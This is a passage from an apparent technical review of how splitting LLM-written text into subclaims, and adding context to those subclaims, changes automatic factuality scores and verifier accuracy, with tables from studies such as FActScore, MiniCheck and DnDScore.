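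where P(C) is the share of subclaims in that cluster. The four separate facts about Ada Lovell form four clusters, which gives log 4, or about 1.39. In the cumulative list, the longest subclaim entails all the others, so there is one cluster and the entropy is zero. DecompScore ranks these two lists the other way round, because the cumulative list is longer.

Semantic entropy thus penalizes repetition, but it still rewards splitting a date into day, month and year, and it does not indicate where to stop splitting.

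Wanner and colleagues argue that the best decomposer gives the best estimate of a text's true precision. They consider R-ND the best, which would make its 33.0% the best estimate here. Their experiment shows that the score changes with the decomposer, but it cannot show which score is closest to the truth, because it has no independent true score for these biographies. It also covers only English biographies, which contain few opinions and little advice.

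### Newer models and other subjects

Later work has replaced the model that does the splitting. The cleanest test is in *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of medical, legal and financial questions. *KnowMT-Bench* scored four models on single questions and on longer conversations, using a measure that combines precision and recall. Replacing the decomposer, Qwen-2.5-32B, with GPT-4o moved none of the eight scores by more than 1.2 points and left the order unchanged. Replacing the verifier with GPT-4o instead raised every score by 8 to 10 points, and a few models changed places.

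Lage and Ostermann changed both steps in their open version of FActScore, using Olmo to split the texts and Gemma to verify the subclaims. Their scores correlate above 0.99 with both sets of automatic scores that Min and colleagues published. The ranking of the models matches only one of those sets, although they report that it is unchanged. In the other set, ChatGPT is narrowly ahead of GPT-4, at 60.4% to 59.9%, while the open version has GPT-4 ahead, at 50.1% to 46.5%. A very high correlation is easy to get when the models range from very weak to fairly strong, and it is weak evidence about how models with similar scores compare.

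The open version's scores are also much lower, and the splitting may be part of the reason. When Lage and Ostermann gave Gemma subclaims that people had corrected, it gave ChatGPT a score of 60.0%, close to the human figure of 58.3%. Gemma is therefore not an especially strict verifier, which suggests that Olmo's subclaims contribute to the low scores. The comparison is loose, though, because the human-corrected subclaims came from biographies of different people.

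The differences in medicine are much larger than these. Huang and colleagues took 300 doctors' replies to patients on Reddit, had a language model expand them, and scored the expanded replies with three decomposers. They turned off FActScore's length penalty to keep the comparison fair.

| Decomposer | Claims per answer | Score, GPT-4o judging from memory | Score, checked against medical literature |
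|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 28.6 | 32.0% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70.5% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 81.9% | 65.2% |

With GPT-4o as the verifier, the same answers score 32% or 82% depending on how they are split into claims. Finer splitting explains little of this difference, because the claims are similar in length, at about 10 tokens (words or parts of words) each for FActScore's prompt and 13 for the other two. The methods differ mainly in what they treat as a claim. FActScore's prompt, designed for biographies, extracts statements such as "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical source could confirm. In a sample of three answers, annotators judged only 19% of its claims valid, compared with 72% for MedScore and 90% for VeriScore. However, VeriScore's high average score leaves out 44 of the 300 answers, because it found no claims in them.

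Small differences between decomposers can also be noise. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

Some software lets users choose how finely to split a text. Ragas, a library for evaluating AI applications, has a metric called *Factual Correctness* that splits an answer and a reference text into claims and compares them. The documentation illustrates the metric's atomicity setting with a sentence that calls Albert Einstein a German theoretical physicist who developed the theory of relativity and contributed to quantum mechanics. High atomicity splits the sentence into three claims, and low atomicity leaves it whole. If only the nationality were wrong, precision would be 67% with high atomicity and 0% with low. A separate setting controls coverage. In the low-coverage example, the claims taken from a sentence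 about Marie Curie omit both of her nationalities, so a mistake in either would not affect the score.

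## Tests against labelled data: when splitting makes verdicts more accurate

One set of medical answers scored 32% with one decomposer and 82% with another, and researchers could not tell from that experiment which score was more accurate. To find out, they need texts that people have already labelled as supported or unsupported. They can then run a verifier on each text twice, once on the whole text and once on its subclaims, combine the subclaim verdicts into one, and count how often each method agrees with the human label. Most of these tests report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so random guessing scores about 50%.

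These tests measure the accuracy of a single verdict on a whole text. Even if splitting made that verdict less accurate, calculating factual precision would still require a list of claims.

### Early results that disagreed

In an early comparison, *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022), Glover, Fancellu and colleagues checked machine-written news summaries against the original articles with small models trained to recognize entailment. With the full article as evidence, splitting each summary into sentences raised average balanced accuracy over six datasets from 72.3% to 76.4%. Splitting the sentences further, into units modelled on Nenkova and Passonneau's, lowered the average score by 0.6 to 3.7 points in all six combinations of three entailment models and two ways of selecting evidence. A rule-based tool produced these units, so clumsy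 splitting may explain part of the loss.

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) did find gains from splitting single sentences. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into subclaims, an entailment model scored each subclaim, and *WiCE* combined the scores with a harmonic mean. The paper measured the chance that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one. On four datasets, splitting raised this figure by 2.4 to 7.0 points when T5-Large was the entailment model. With the larger T5-3B, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.0.

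Some features of the test favour splitting. The WiCE labels for whole sentences come from the subclaim labels, so the reference answers themselves depended on the split. Kamoi and colleagues also left out sentences that GPT-3.5 did not split, and on two of the other datasets they used only the 500 longest claims.

They also report that GPT-4, given the right evidence, judged 92% of subclaims correctly but only 77% of whole claims. Most of this apparent advantage disappears when the subclaim verdicts are combined into a verdict on the claim. A claim had three subclaims on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of getting three verdicts right is 0.92³, or 78%. Splitting could still improve accuracy a little, because some errors on subclaims don't change the verdict on the claim. For example, a claim with one unsupported part is still unsupported if the verifier wrongly rejects another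 part as well.

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used the same splitting prompt on ten datasets, one of which already consisted of short facts. It applied the strict rule to the subclaim verdicts.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, whole claims | Balanced accuracy, split claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% |
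| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% |

Splitting helped some verifiers and hurt others, with no clear relation to how well they performed. It also multiplied the time and cost of checking by two to four. For GPT-4, the cost of the whole test rose from $107 to $212. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting at this stage until it brings a clear benefit, but they add that it may still be necessary for finding evidence, which their tests supplied with each claim.

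Tang and colleagues' own model, MiniCheck-FT5, had in a sense already learned to split claims. To make its training data, they broke claims into facts and had GPT-4 write a document supporting all of them. GPT-4 then wrote near-copies of the document, each lacking a piece of information that one fact depended on. A model trained on such pairs has to check every fact in a claim in a single pass, so a separate decomposer can add little.

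A third result came from FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers with human labels. Splitting the answers into claims made ChatGPT a more accurate verifier but GPT-4 a less accurate one. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) cite this conflict as the reason for their own, larger comparison.

### Four datasets and three verifiers

Hu and colleagues used short claims from two datasets, with Wikipedia sentences from WiCE and political statements from ClaimDecomp. They also used two sets of longer answers, 184 from ChatGPT (taken from FELM) and 396 from Bing Chat, which are about five times as long. GPT-4o-mini split the texts using the prompts of VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. The verifiers were AlignScore, GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

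| Dataset | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's split | WiCE's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
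| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| Bing Chat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| Bing Chat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Bing Chat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Of the three verifiers, splitting improved AlignScore in 11 of 12 comparisons, MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. On every dataset, FActScore's prompt, which produces the most subclaims, helped AlignScore and hurt the other two. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak verifiers and tends to harm strong ones.

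The pattern is real, but AlignScore is an unusual example of a weak verifier. Without splitting, it hardly beats guessing on any of the four datasets, and its best result with splitting is 56.9%. On WiCE, MiniCheck scores 80.0% when given whole claims, far better than AlignScore does with split ones.

The small gains also depended on which model did the splitting. When Hu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B with the same prompts, AlignScore's gain on WiCE from FActScore's prompt became a loss, with accuracy at 52.4%. GPT-4o-mini's gain on FELM from VeriScore's prompt also became a loss, with accuracy at 62.5%. The original FELM gain was tiny. The published recall figures imply that GPT-4o-mini judged 122 of the 184 answers correctly when they were whole, 124 with VeriScore's split and 105 with FActScore's. MiniCheck's losses on WiCE are more robust, since they were about as large when Llama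 did the splitting.

The same recall figures show that splitting mostly changed how readily a verifier approved an answer. With FActScore's split, MiniCheck approved 138 of the FELM answers instead of 59, while GPT-4o-mini approved 74 instead of 119. The way the verifiers received evidence probably accounts for much of this. MiniCheck and AlignScore scored each search result separately and kept the highest score, so a whole answer could pass only if one web page supported all of it. On Bing Chat's long answers, AlignScore approved about one in 200 of those it should have approved. Splitting lets each subclaim match a different page. GPT-4o-mini received all ten results together, so it didn't need this help, and splitting mainly added more chances for a low score to lower the harmonic mean.

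Hu and colleagues also report F1 scores, which can rise even when balanced accuracy falls. F1 here combines the share of approved answers that are really supported with the share of supported answers that the verifier approves. On FELM, FActScore's split raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48% to 68%, but its balanced accuracy fell slightly. A verifier that approved every answer would have an F1 of 70%.

### Errors in the split

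Hu and colleagues read cases in which the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting, and sorted the faults into four types.

- **Omission of context.** The subclaims leave out a key statement or the link between two statements. In one example, France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The subclaims kept the cancellations and lost the reason.
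- **Ambiguity.** A subclaim no longer identifies its subject, as in "The bacterium was discovered in 1882".
- **Over-decomposition.** The list repeats itself or breaks up simple facts. It may also include filler, such as "I am an AI language model".
- **Alteration of meaning.** The subclaims say something different from the text. One text asserted that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank. The decomposer turned this into statements that they had not.

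The last example shows the most damaging kind of fault, because a verifier would correctly mark each subclaim as true and so approve a false text.

Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the faults in larger samples. FActScore's prompt mostly led to over-decomposition, and VeriScore's more often led to omissions. These findings rely on GPT-4o's labels, and the four types of fault come only from cases where splitting did harm.

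Hu and colleagues also had a model look for these faults in a split and revise it, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier.

| Dataset | Unsplit | FActScore's split | After revision | VeriScore's split | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp | 58.4% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| FELM | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| Bing Chat | 54.6% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

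Revision made verdicts more accurate in every case, and it helped most where FActScore's prompt had lowered accuracy most. After revision, verdicts based on each of the six splits were slightly more accurate than those based on the unsplit text. Some of the recovery may come from splitting less, because the instructions allowed the model to keep a text as a single claim if it needed no splitting.

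More recent evidence suggests that a careful decomposer makes few serious faults, and that the faults it does make have little effect on scores. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, manually checked 120 text segments and found faulty splits in 11, or 9%. Kamoi and colleagues had found a similar share, 8.6%, in 2023 with a much older model. Most of the faults in *VetScore* were slight shifts in meaning, and none was an invention or an omission. Correcting the 11 splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120 segments.

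### The trade-off as a formula

Hu and colleagues explain their results as a balance between easier judgments and added errors:

gain = A(split) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

A is the verifier's accuracy, which should be higher on short subclaims than on a whole text. The error rate e is the chance that retrieval goes wrong with one search for the whole text. E is the error rate after splitting, which is larger because it includes faults in the split and the accumulated errors of many searches.

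Suppose E is 0.08 and e is 0.02. Splitting the text might raise a strong verifier's accuracy from 90% to 95% and a weak verifier's from 70% to 85%.

| Verifier | Unsplit | Split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 | 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874 | −0.008 |
| Weak | 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686 | 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.782 | +0.096 |

Splitting halves the strong verifier's own error rate, but the verifier still does worse overall. With these values of E and e, splitting helps only if it raises A by at least 6.5% of its original value, since 0.98/0.92 is 1.065.

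The formula is useful for thinking about the problem, but it hasn't been properly tested. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the error rates, and the formula can fit almost any result if E and e can be chosen freely. It also assumes that every fault makes the verdict wrong, which the *VetScore* check contradicts.

Hu and colleagues define A as accuracy on an input of a given complexity, so A(split) would be the accuracy on one subclaim. But a text with five subclaims needs five verdicts. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 77%. The formula works only if A(split) means the accuracy of the combined verdict, which depends on the aggregation rule as well as the verifier.

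### Longer and shorter texts

If the formula is right, splitting should help more with longer texts, because they are harder to judge as a whole. Hu and colleagues tested this in three ways.

Hu and colleagues first lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences preceding each one in its Wikipedia article. With MiniCheck as the verifier, the score without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%. The three splits scored 55.6%, 56.5% and 55.9%, so splitting no longer lowered the score. They take this as support for their explanation.

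The longer texts kept their old labels, which may no longer be correct. An annotator had marked the last sentence as supported, but nobody had checked the sentences added before it, which average over 120 tokens, compared with 27 for the claim itself. If one of the added sentences lacks support, a verifier that correctly rejects the passage is marked wrong. Texts labelled unsupported don't have this problem, because adding sentences can't make them supported. Bad labels would therefore make verifiers appear to reject too many supported texts, which is consistent with the unsplit baseline's F1 falling from 72% to 25%. The splits' advantage is at most one point, and because the labels are unreliable and the scores are close to guessing, it is very weak evidence that splitting helps with long texts.

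To test the opposite case, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to cut the FELM answers into short claims, then split those claims again, with MiniCheck still as the verifier. All three splitting methods lost between one and three points on the short claims, whereas two of them had gained about two points on the full answers. This fits the formula, but the claims had already been split once, so splitting them again was unlikely to help anyway.

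The third test is the best. Hu and colleagues built 3,000 texts, each from one to nine single-sentence claims in the Bing Chat data. They labelled a text unsupported if the evidence refuted any claim in it, so the label depended on which claims the text contained. GPT-4o then split each text into a fixed number of pieces, from two to nine. For single-sentence texts, F1 fell as the number of pieces increased. For longer texts, F1 rose and then fell, and the number of pieces that gave the highest F1 never exceeded the number of sentences.

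That agrees with what Glover and colleagues found on summaries two years earlier, with different models and a different kind of text. Splitting a long text into sentences or slightly larger pieces often helps, but splitting the sentences further often does not. The result is still weakened by the labelling, because claims without any evidence were labelled as supported, while a verifier would normally reject them.

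### Training a decomposer to suit its verifier

If the best size of a subclaim depends on the verifier, a decomposer could learn that size from the verifier's responses. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, called dynamic decomposition, in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. They measure a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has size 0 and a claim with four has size 2. They measure the verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama3-8B's confidence was highest for claims with one fact, while the confidence of a T5 model fine-tuned on FActScore data was highest for claims with four.

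Dynamic decomposition adds a small network that uses the current list of subclaims to determine whether to split the next one in two. Training rewards the network when a split raises the verifier's confidence. Lu and colleagues tested the method on claims they built by joining human-labelled facts from FActScore biographies. On claims from PerplexityAI with two or four facts, it was on average 12 percentage points more accurate than existing prompts.

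The trained decomposer did much worse on claims from ChatGPT. Lu and colleagues' figures show losses in accuracy for those with two or four facts, although their paper describes the gains on ChatGPT claims as negligible. In five of six comparisons, the decomposer was less accurate than all four prompts. For four-fact claims with retrieved evidence, it reached 65% accuracy, against 81% to 89% for the prompts.

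The likely reason is that it made the verifier approve more claims. Several combinations of prompt and verifier score exactly 83.5% on four-fact ChatGPT claims, and several score exactly 39.2% on the PerplexityAI claims. These are probably the scores a verifier gets by rejecting every claim. If so, most of the joined ChatGPT claims are false and most of the PerplexityAI ones are true, so a method that approves more often will score well on PerplexityAI and badly on ChatGPT, whether or not it can tell true claims from false ones.

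A later test in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. With dynamic decomposition, the verifier approved 94% of the supported Bing Chat answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. The method barely split the answers, producing 1.7 subclaims for each. Rewarding confidence was a poor choice, since a verifier can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

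Magomere and colleagues reward correct verdicts instead. They first train Llama-3.1-8B on splits written by a much larger model. They then train it further with rewards for correct formatting, for leading MiniCheck to the right verdict, and for the quality of the subclaims as judged by another model. The table gives averages over six test settings, with MiniCheck as the verifier. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts.

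| Decomposer | Subclaims per text | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt, Llama 8B | 22.9 | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's prompt, Llama 8B | 8.3 | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| New prompt, Llama 8B untrained | 7.8 | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| New prompt, Llama 405B untrained | 8.7 | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| New prompt, Llama 8B trained | 8.1 | 71.4% | 71.8% |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperforms an untrained one fifty times its size. The reward for quality also seems necessary in training. With only the rewards for format and correct verdicts, the model wrote fewer subclaims and improved on biographies like those it had trained on. But on FELM, which contains other kinds of text, its macro-F1 fell from 68.6% to 64.9%, or to 58.9% with a cruder version of the verdict reward. Even with all three rewards, it scored 67.2% on FELM, lower than before training.

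The main comparison shows which way of splitting works best, but it doesn't include unsplit text, so it can't show whether splitting helps. Hu and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison with unsplit text in two of the six settings, because they used the same verifier and a similar search. On FELM, which has the shorter answers, MiniCheck scored 56.8% on unsplit answers and 56.4% with the trained decomposer, so splitting made no real difference. On the longer Bing Chat answers, splitting improved the score by about three points, from 52.2% to 55.5%.

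Changing the verifier also reduced the benefit. With ClearCheck-8B in place of MiniCheck, the trained decomposer had higher balanced accuracy than untrained Llama in four of the six settings and lower in the other two. On Bing Chat, where answers had more than 30 subclaims, the trained decomposer's macro-F1 was 19% because ClearCheck rejected too many answers.

### Stronger verifiers

AI models in late 2026 are far better than any verifier in these experiments, and the formula implies a limit on how much splitting can help them. If E is 0.08 and e is 0.02, even a verifier that never misjudges a split text will be right only 92% of the time, so splitting can't help a verifier whose accuracy on whole texts is above 94% (0.92/0.98).

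But stronger models also write better splits and search queries, which lowers E. If E falls to 0.03, splitting improves the strong verifier in the earlier example from 0.882 to 0.922. Under the formula, the value of splitting as models improve therefore depends on whether verifiers get better at judging whole texts faster than decomposition and search become more reliable. Splitting is most likely to become pointless for a single sentence with its evidence attached. It is more likely to remain useful for a long answer that needs evidence from twenty web pages, because someone or something still has to work out what to search for. One could split a text to find the evidence and then judge the whole text at once, which would avoid the problem of combining verdicts.

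*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of evidence from the effect of splitting. The researchers split 399 Twitter rumours about breaking news into 1,169 subclaims with FActScore's method, then checked the subclaims by hand. The true-or-false labels for the rumours came from an existing dataset and did not depend on the split, which makes this a fairer test than WiCE. Annotators marked the news article passages relevant to each subclaim and judged whether the subclaim was true. The verifier was Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

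| What Qwen3-14B received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim and its articles | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Subclaims, human verdicts, all articles repeated for each | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Subclaims, human verdicts, matched passages | 62.7% | 65.6% |
| Subclaims, matched passages, no verdicts | 54.9% | 62.2% |
| Subclaims, model's verdicts, matched passages | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Subclaims, model's verdicts, all articles repeated | 43.4% | 44.1% |

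The clear gain came only when the model had both the matched passages and the human verdicts, which together gave it most of the answer. When it used a model's verdicts and the full set of articles, as an automatic system might, its balanced accuracy fell below guessing. Using the matched passages prevented this drop, but people had chosen those passages.

Akhter and colleagues also tested adding subclaims on two other datasets, which had neither matched passages nor verdicts for the subclaims. Adding them lowered macro-F1 from 75.5% to 68.8% on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and gives several sources per claim. Macro-F1 barely changed on COVID-Fact, which gives one source per claim.

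These results suggest that poor evidence can cancel the benefit of splitting even for a verifier that reasons before it answers. They don't show whether the same is true of the best current models, because Qwen3-14B is small by 2026 standards and Magomere and colleagues' verifiers were smaller still. A better test would give a frontier model the same evidence for whole and split texts, and use labels from people who had never seen the split versions.

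## Experiments on how much context each claim should carry

Hu and colleagues found that some splits leave out context or fail to identify a subclaim's subject. Adding context to each subclaim can fix this, but adding too much causes other errors. Suppose a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson yields the subclaim "She won a medal in 1986". A verifier cannot tell who "she" is. Changing "she" to "Ann Jansson" may not be enough, because a page about another Ann Jansson could confirm the claim. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) use a similar example in *Molecular Facts* and also show what happens when a subclaim includes too much context. Adding that Jansson was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF makes clear who she is, but few pages that mention the medal will also give her birthdate and club, so a strict verifier would reject the claim because of details the claim was not meant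 to test.

### What a claim needs in order to stand alone

Decontextualizing a claim usually means making it keep its original meaning when read alone, a definition that comes from *Decontextualization: Making Sentences Stand-Alone* (Choi et al., 2021). Choi and colleagues allowed four kinds of edit: replacing pronouns and completing names, removing linking words such as "however", adding a phrase that sets the scope of the statement, and adding background information. They asked annotators to change as little as possible but, as Gunjal and Durrett point out, gave no rule for choosing between possible edits.

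Gunjal and Durrett supply such a rule. They call a claim with the right amount of context a "molecular fact", and it must meet two criteria. The first, decontextuality, is the definition above. The second is minimality. Write M for the set of rewrites that meet the first criterion, and E(m) for the set of documents that fully support a rewrite m. The best rewrite is then

m* = argmax |E(m)|, over all m in M

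which means the one that the most documents support. For example, "Jason Martin, the rugby player" is better than a version that names one of his former clubs, because more pages about him will mention the sport than the club.

Nobody can count every supporting document, so the method approximates this choice with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the model names the claim's main subject, lists from memory other people or things with the same name, and picks a type of detail that would tell them apart. For example, it picks profession for Charles Osgood, a name shared by a television commentator and a psychologist. In the second, the model finds that detail in the surrounding text and adds it to the claim, giving "Charles Osgood, the commentator". If the model lists nothing else with the same name, it adds no such detail.

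The method assumes that each claim contains only one ambiguous name. Metropolitansky and Larson also object that the model's memory may be wrong, and that the method forces the model to pick one reading even when the text doesn't make clear which is correct. Their own extraction method, Claimify, leaves out sentences whose ambiguity the text doesn't resolve.

### When added context makes a supported claim fail

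Gunjal and Durrett built a controlled test to measure the harm from too much context, using 812 claims from long ChatGPT answers. They rewrote the claims with SAFE's prompt, which mainly resolves vague references, and with a simple prompt that leaves more room for adding information. They looked for rewritten claims that now contained a second fact from the same answer.

One answer contained the subclaim "The album was released in 2018". The rewritten version added the album's title, *Blackpink in Your Area*, and the detail that it was a compilation. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote an article that supported the other facts in the answer but did not mention that the album was a compilation. If the verifier, AlignScore, accepted the original subclaim but rejected the rewritten one, the added detail had changed the verdict.

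| Rewriting prompt | Claims with a second fact and a usable article | Claims that changed from supported to unsupported | Changes that Gunjal and Durrett blamed on unnecessary context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE's | 8.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Simple | 23.4% | 13.4% | 9.6% |

All the percentages are shares of the whole set of claims. The last column comes from Gunjal and Durrett's review of the changed verdicts. They judged that 56% of the changes with SAFE's prompt, and 28% of those with the simple prompt, did not involve unnecessary context. Some of the added details were needed to identify the subject, such as the release year in a claim about a group's first full-length album. In other cases, the entailment model had wrongly found a second fact in the claim.

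These figures count the vulnerable claims. Fewer would fail against real evidence, because the model wrote each article to leave out the added detail, while a real page might well say that the album is a compilation. If every vulnerable claim failed, factual precision would fall by roughly 2 points with SAFE's prompt and 10 with the simple one.

The risk of misplacing an error somewhere in an answer is much larger than the risk for a single claim. Gunjal and Durrett calculate that in an answer with 15 claims, if failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 23% at a failure rate of 1.7% per claim and 78% at 9.6%. They did not test their own molecular method this way, so the test does not show whether that method avoids the problem.

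### Claims about people who share a name

Their second experiment tests whether claims carry too little context. It uses 726 human-labelled claims from biographies of people with common names, such as Dick Hanley, the name of both a swimmer and a footballer. The verifier checks each claim against the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the human label. For a supported claim, the right person's page must also be the only one that supports it.

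| Version of the claim | Average length | Correct verdicts | Supported claims that matched several pages | Supported claims that matched no page | Unsupported claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 16.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 12.0% | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Molecular method | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

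The last three columns are shares of all 726 claims. Every kind of rewriting reduced matches with the wrong person but also increased the number of supported claims that no page confirmed.

The simple prompt gave the most correct verdicts mainly because 84% of the claims were supported and it did best on those. The published accuracies imply that the verifier caught 26 of the 116 unsupported claims without added context, 39 with the simple prompt and 45 with the molecular method. The molecular method therefore did best at catching errors, but it caught only six more than the simple prompt, and the verifier still missed 61% of the unsupported claims.

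The same figures show how context would change a score that counts a claim as supported if any page supports it. People approved 84.0% of the claims. The verifier would have approved 94.6% without added context, 92.1% with SAFE's prompt, 90.7% with the simple prompt and 89.0% with the molecular method. The molecular method comes closest to the human figure, but more than half of its 5.6-point drop from the score without context comes from wrongly rejecting more supported claims. Those rejections account for 3.0 points, and approving fewer unsupported claims accounts for the other 2.6.

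Gunjal and Durrett also checked whether 25 rewritten claims from each method had the right amount of context. The molecular method got it right in 13, added too much in 6 and left 6 ambiguous. SAFE's prompt never added too much but left 19 ambiguous, while the simple prompt added too much to 14. The sample is small, but as in the larger test, SAFE's prompt tended to add little context and the simple prompt a lot. None of the three methods works well where a biography switches midway from one person to another with the same name.

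### Whether missing context changes the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that nobody can reliably judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. They imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulation. A decomposer extracts "John Smith supports government regulations", which reads like a complete claim. But a search might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare or AI, and the verifier would then mark the claim false. That evidence does not contradict the original sentence, because Smith was talking about electric vehicles.

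A claim can also leave out context and still be easy to check. For example, the claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped Bush become president does not name the court, but a fact-checker would know it can only be the US Supreme Court. Metropolitansky and Larson conclude that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict, and they test this in three steps.

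1. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the text allows. For Smith, this adds the podcast, the episode and its subject.
2. The system searches for evidence separately for the short claim and the full one.
3. A verifier judges each version on its own evidence. If the short claim passes, the verifier also checks whether the same evidence supports the full version.

They ran the test on nearly 50,000 claims that four methods extracted from the 396 Bing Chat answers, using GPT-4o throughout. The table shows the results when the evidence came from Google. DnD is the prompt that Wanner and colleagues wrote for DnDScore.

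| Extraction method | Only the short claim had support | Only the full claim had support | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 6.5% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 7.4% | 4.5% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 7.0% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 7.1% | 5.9% | 13.0% |

With evidence from Bing, the verdict changed for 12.5% to 13.5% of claims across the four methods. These results are surprisingly close, since the methods add context in different ways. Some of the changes may be noise from searching twice. Metropolitansky and Larson did not check how often a verdict changes when the same claim goes through the search again, which would have separated noise from the effect of context.

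A change of verdict also doesn't show which version is better. When only the short claim has support, the verifier may have matched it to the wrong person or event, or the search may have missed evidence for a detail added in the full version. In the Smith example, the short claim not only lacks context but is arguably unfaithful to its source. The test requires the full version to entail the short one, but someone can support rules for electric vehicles without supporting regulation in general.

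The changes in the two directions partly cancel out in a score. Replacing every short claim with its full version would still lower the score, because of another group of claims that the researchers do not count as changed verdicts. For these claims, 5.3% to 6.2% of the total, the search on the short version found evidence that supported both versions, but the search on the full version found no support. With this group included, the published figures imply a drop in factual precision of 7 to 8 points with Google and 8 to 10 with Bing. Long claims make poor search queries, so it may be better to search with the short version and add the context later.

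The test also detects correct verdicts that rest on the wrong evidence. If a text calls Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, a decomposer may extract "Miller has been described as an architect", which a page about a building architect called John Miller would confirm. With Google, 8% to 10% of claims were supported in both their short and full versions, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. These cases do not change the score, but they would mislead anyone who followed the citation.

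### Showing the verifier both versions

Wanner and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by keeping the subclaim short and giving the context separately. They illustrate the problem with a made-up biography that says of Quentin Tarantino, "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema," where only the decade is wrong. The table shows how the order of splitting and adding context affects the score, with false subclaims in italics.

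| Procedure | Subclaims about Tarantino | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | was a director; *worked in 1930s cinema*; was highly influential in directing | 67% |
| Split, then add context | *was an influential 1930s director*; *worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director*; *was highly influential in directing in the 1930s* | 0% |
| Add context, then split | is an American filmmaker; was an influential director; *worked in 1930s cinema*; was highly influential in directing | 75% |

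In the Tarantino biography, adding context after splitting copies the wrong decade into every subclaim. Adding it before splitting creates an extra subclaim about Tarantino's nationality and job. The biography's first sentence already gives that information, so it is counted twice.

In DnDScore, GPT-4o mini produces each subclaim and a rewritten version that can stand alone. The verifier receives the reference document and the rewritten version as context, and is asked whether the short subclaim is true. This should let the verifier work out who "he" is without also checking the decade each time. Wanner and colleagues tested DnDScore on the biographies from their earlier experiment and on answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

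| What the verifier judged | Biographies | Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short subclaim alone | 35.9% | 70.4% |
| Rewritten claim alone | 47.7% | 77.9% |
| Short subclaim, with the rewritten claim as context | 51.6% | 90.8% |

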